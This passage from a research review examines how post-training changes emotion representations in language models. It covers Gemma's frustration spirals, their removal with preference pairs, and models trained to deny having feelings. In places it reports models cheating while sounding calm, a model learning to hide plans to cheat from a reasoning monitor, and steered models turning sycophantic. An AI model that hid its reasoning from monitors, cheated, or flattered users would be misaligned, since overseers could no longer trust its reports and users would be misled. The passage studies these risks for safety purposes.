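Many open models are released in both base and instruction-tuned versions (instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests). Keeman studied three such pairs and trained separate probes for each version, which avoids the problem of reusing probes from before tuning. In every pair, the probes could tell emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly before and after tuning. Scores for identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed were slightly lower after tuning, but the margins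 of error overlap.

Keeman also used silhouette scores to measure how well the activations separated into groups. The score compares how close each text is to others in its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and scores near 0 mean that the groups overlap heavily. Keeman grouped the texts first by emotion and then by whether they contained emotion words. The table gives the scores before and after tuning.

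| Model | Identifying the emotion (AUROC) | Grouping by emotion | Grouping by presence of emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.954 → 0.933 | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 |
| Llama 8B | 0.988 → 0.981 | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.989 → 0.987 | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 |

In the larger Llama model, tuning made emotion a stronger basis for grouping than the presence of emotion words. Keeman concludes that tuning reorganises emotion representations built in pretraining. But the opposite happened in Gemma, and the grouping scores are all close to zero. Keeman calls the analysis exploratory.

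The result for Llama 8B may also have a simpler explanation, because Keeman recorded the activations just before the model named an emotion. A model that has learned to answer questions may already have computed its answer by that point. If so, its activations for a story about an urn and for a sentence containing "devastated" would be similar because it is about to output "grief" in both cases. Recording the activations in the middle of the scene, before any question, would test this.

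In the smallest model, tuning seems to have made the steps from scene to answer easier to disrupt, although probes could still detect the emotion afterwards. In Keeman's layer-removal test on scenes without emotion words, 12 of the 16 attention layers mattered greatly in the tuned version, compared with 7 in the base version.

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) measured how distinct the vectors for 20 emotions are by their average similarity (lower means more distinct). When the vectors came from stories the models wrote, fine-tuning lowered the similarity from 0.633 to 0.441 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 0.531 to 0.493 in one with 8 billion. It made almost no difference in Mistral 7B (0.439 and 0.442). When the models only read prepared passages, fine-tuning changed the similarity by at most 0.07.

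Jeong infers that the effect of tuning depends on the model family and that tuning mostly affects writing. The first point agrees with Keeman's mixed results. The second is less certain, because a base model often ignores a request for a story about a frightened person, so its vectors may be less distinct simply because its stories contain less fear. Activations in some models also point in similar directions whatever the text, and Jeong measured this tendency in the tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama but not in its base version. The paper's list of models omits some that appear in its results, including Mistral, so the figures need replication.

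### How post-training made Gemma despair

In these comparisons, tuning mostly left emotions as readable as before, but it can have a much larger effect on what models express. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. The tasks ranged from easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, to impossible puzzles, such as reaching 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150.

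Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. It counted only explicit expressions, so repeated attempts at a problem did not raise the score. A second judge's scores were within one point of Claude's on 78% of a sample. After seven rejections, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of conversations. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1%. A typical Gemma reply at this level was "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." At the top of the scale, Gemma's replies deteriorated into capital letters and rows of crying faces.

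To find out where this came from, the researchers compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. A base model has not learned to take turns in a conversation, so they gave each model the beginning of a reply and let it continue. They took these beginnings from 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, which Claude paraphrased to remove Gemma's style. Some beginnings stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and others stopped where the first emotional phrase began.

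The three base models behaved similarly. On number puzzles, their average scores never exceeded 1.5. On other questions, where the models continued text that stopped at the first sign of emotion, 14% of the OLMo base model's continuations scored 5 or more for distress, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo but raised it in Gemma. When the text began neutrally, 6% of the tuned Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo.

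Pretraining had therefore given all three families the ability to write distress, and post-training determined how readily the assistant did so. Soligo and colleagues can't say which part of Gemma's post-training was responsible because they had no access to its details, but two of their control experiments offer a clue. Frustration did not rise when the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer. When the user rejected each answer but a placeholder hid the model's earlier replies, about 14% of replies to the puzzles scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the normal version.

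Gemma's distress was thus self-reinforcing. A model trained to predict text tends to continue a desperate passage in the same tone, and a small difference in the first reply can grow with every turn. Gemma's habit of apologising effusively might be enough to start this. If so, post-training could have produced the despair without rewarding it directly, by rewarding a style of apology that turns into despair when the user keeps saying no.

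### Calming Gemma with 280 pairs

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Reassuring Gemma in the prompt helped, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more. They collected the calmest of these replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and fine-tuned Gemma on 650 of them mixed with ordinary training examples, but this failed. A second version, with replies in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, made Gemma slightly more emotional. This may be because Gemma's replies also became more than twice as long on some questions, which left more room to express frustration.

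Preference optimisation worked much better. This method uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. For each pair, the loss is

−log *σ*(0.1 × (*a* − *b*))

where *a* is how much the log probability of the calm reply has risen since training began, *b* is the same for the frustrated reply, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). At the start, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the calm reply stays as likely as it was and the log probability of the frustrated one falls by 20, the loss drops to 0.13. Spread over a reply of 500 tokens, that is a fall of only 0.04 per token. Training on calm replies alone tells a model what to write, but the pairs also tell it what to avoid.

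Fine-tuning on just 280 preference pairs, all about number puzzles, cut the average share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions, hostile users, and open-ended conversations in which another model tried to provoke anger, fear or depression. Scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall. Some of the preferred replies still expressed feeling, including one that the judge had scored 0, which contained the line "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

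The loss depends only on the probabilities of replies, so it would fall just as far whether Gemma stopped becoming frustrated or still became frustrated but stopped showing it. Soligo and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities in two ways.

The first test repeated the training but changed only some of the layers. Changing the last 20 layers did little, while changing only layers 30 to 35, near the middle of the network, worked almost as well as changing every layer. If Gemma had only learned to filter out distressed words at the end, changing the late layers should have been enough. But the tone of a reply may also be set in the middle layers, so the training could still have affected the planned expression more than any representation of emotion behind it.

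Second, they looked for emotion directly in the activations. They translated the activations at each layer into scores for the words in Gemma's vocabulary, then averaged the scores of about 1,200 words for six basic emotions. Both versions of Gemma read the same frustrated conversations, so calmer text couldn't explain lower scores in the retrained version. In one long conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, and sadness later replaced anger. In the retrained version, neither score averaged more than 0.2. Over 12 such conversations, the highest scores in any layer were about 1.5 in the original and 0.5 in the retrained version. The original Gemma's scores were already high before it expressed any emotion.

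This is good evidence of a change inside the network, but the method measures how strongly the activations favour emotion words, which the training taught Gemma to avoid. It could miss a pattern that made Gemma give up sooner or cheat on a puzzle without favouring the word "frustrated". A stricter test would be to steer both versions with a frustration vector and compare what they do as well as what they write.

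Loss of the representations is the easiest outcome to rule out, because the retrained model did as well as before on questions about other people's emotions. When the researchers gave it the beginning of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same share as the base model's. Gemma's case therefore looks most like Claude's, in that the representations survived but became active less readily.

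### The risk of teaching concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising emotional expression may leave a model's negative representations as they were and teach it to hide them, and that the habit of hiding could then spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They didn't test this, but the argument follows from how such training works, because a model can avoid a penalty on desperate words either by not being desperate or by not sounding it. Claude cheated while sounding composed when it was steered with the "desperate" vector, which shows that a model can act desperately without sounding desperate.

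The results from Gemma count against the warning in one respect, because changing only the late layers, the obvious way to hide distress, hardly worked with this method and amount of data. Soligo and colleagues are not much reassured, since Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest to them that it can't manage its expression strategically, and a more capable model might. They are most wary of training that targets a model's written reasoning, where signs of emotion could help people notice a problem. A similar problem has occurred with cheating. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing about plans to cheat in its reasoning, and it learned to keep cheating without writing the plans down.

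Removing the negative representations themselves could also do harm. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model without them might fail to recognise worrying situations. One example could be a user reporting a dangerous dose of Tylenol. Steering Claude towards the happy, loving or calm vectors made it agree with users too readily, while steering it away from them made it harsh. Sofroniew and colleagues would prefer a model that disagrees honestly and warmly. They also suggest monitoring the emotion vectors during use, so that a spike in the desperation vector triggers closer checks even when the model's wording is calm.

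### Models that deny having feelings

Many assistants answer any question about their feelings with a sentence like "As an AI, I don't experience emotions." Whether or not that sentence is true, a fixed answer makes it easier to test whether training can stop a representation from being expressed. *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”* (2026) describes such a test. Every model examined had a direction that separated pleasant from unpleasant inputs. Activity along it varied with the news a model had received, even while the model gave the same denial every time.

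The researchers then made each model answer the same prompt twice, once with a denial and once without, and used the difference in activations to find a direction for the denial. In 4 of 16 models, removing this direction produced answers that varied with the situation. Qwen 2.5 72B responded to news of a cancer in remission with "gratitude and relief", and to a request to sort 500 records with "balance and composure". When the researchers held activity along the pleasant–unpleasant direction fixed, the answers stopped varying. So these models already had information about valence, and the denial had kept it out of their answers.

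The answers may only be predictions, learned in pretraining, of what a person would say on hearing such news. Even then, the denial would have kept a representation from affecting the reply. The larger problem is that the method failed in most of the models. Some still gave the denial, some produced gibberish, and some dropped the denial but gave the same new answer in every situation. We can't tell from these failures whether those models lack the information or keep it in a form that the method doesn't reach.

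Such a block can be narrow. Researchers trained a much smaller network, which plays a talking fish, on invented conversations that included denials of feeling. It denied having feelings when they asked "how do you feel right now?", but not when they first told it that it had just been given delicious food. Training had blocked its reports for one kind of question but not the other, so a researcher who tried only the direct question would have overestimated what the training hid.

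*Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026) describes a test that adds the emotion from outside. One method gives a model (Qwen3-32B or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) a 975-word argument that language models can't feel emotions and gets it to agree. The other, used only on Qwen, fine-tunes the model on 1,200 of its own answers written under the influence of that argument, with the argument removed. A control version gets the same fine-tuning, but with an argument that it can't count letters.

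The model then processes a prepared answer to a dull question, such as how a doorknob latch works, while Kalfus adds an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing. Kalfus asks the model whether it felt anything only after the steering has stopped, because an active vector could put emotional words into the answer directly. If the answers of a model trained to deny feelings still depended on the vector, the training would not have fully stopped the activations from affecting its reports. If the model always gave the same denial, researchers would need to check its other choices to see whether the emotion was hidden or had no lasting effect.

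Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models. A model's choices are safer evidence than its self-descriptions for the narrower question of whether training has cut off a representation.

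### How training bypasses or damages a feature

Earlier research on toxicity suggests how these outcomes come about. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference optimisation to make the language model GPT-2 write less toxic text. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words survived almost unchanged, but training had shifted the activations so that they rarely triggered those parts. The researchers could also bring the toxic behaviour back. The same mechanism could explain Gemma's relapse after a distressed beginning, which may shift the activations back to where they trigger the surviving parts.

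Jain, Kirk and colleagues found something similar in small networks trained on artificial tasks (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). Fine-tuning usually left the old abilities in place and added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the network used them. A little more training quickly revived an ability that had seemed lost. A model's fixed denial of feelings looks like such a wrapper.

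The newer results show that a thin change need not be at the end of the network. The denial direction in the four successful models was strongest 50% to 65% of the way through, and the most effective layers for calming Gemma were also near the middle. *The Geometry* suggests that changes may move into earlier layers because developers often penalise a model for straying from its base model's outputs. This explanation is still a guess, because when the researchers added the penalty to the fish network, the change moved only from the last layer to about 90% of the way through, and the denial no longer took hold.

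Fine-tuning can also damage the features a model has already learned. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this in image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The usual method adds an output layer with random values and trains the whole network at once. While the output layer is still inaccurate, training also changes the older features to compensate, but mainly for pictures like those in the new dataset. Features for other pictures change much less, so the two sets of features no longer match and the output layer misclassifies unfamiliar pictures. Training the output layer first, then the rest of the network, reduces the damage.

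An emotion classifier could suffer in the same way. If a company fine-tunes a network on photographs of posed scowls, training may reshape its features for anger around scowling. The network would then score well on new photographs of scowls but do worse than before on a man who is quietly furious. The comparisons between base and post-trained models did not test for this harm, since they used general assistants and mostly obvious emotions. Researchers could test for it by fine-tuning a language model on short, openly emotional sentences and comparing its performance before and after on scenes like the widow's table. A sensible precaution is to keep some stories with hidden emotions and delayed consequences in the fine-tuning data, so that the objective still rewards tracking what people feel.
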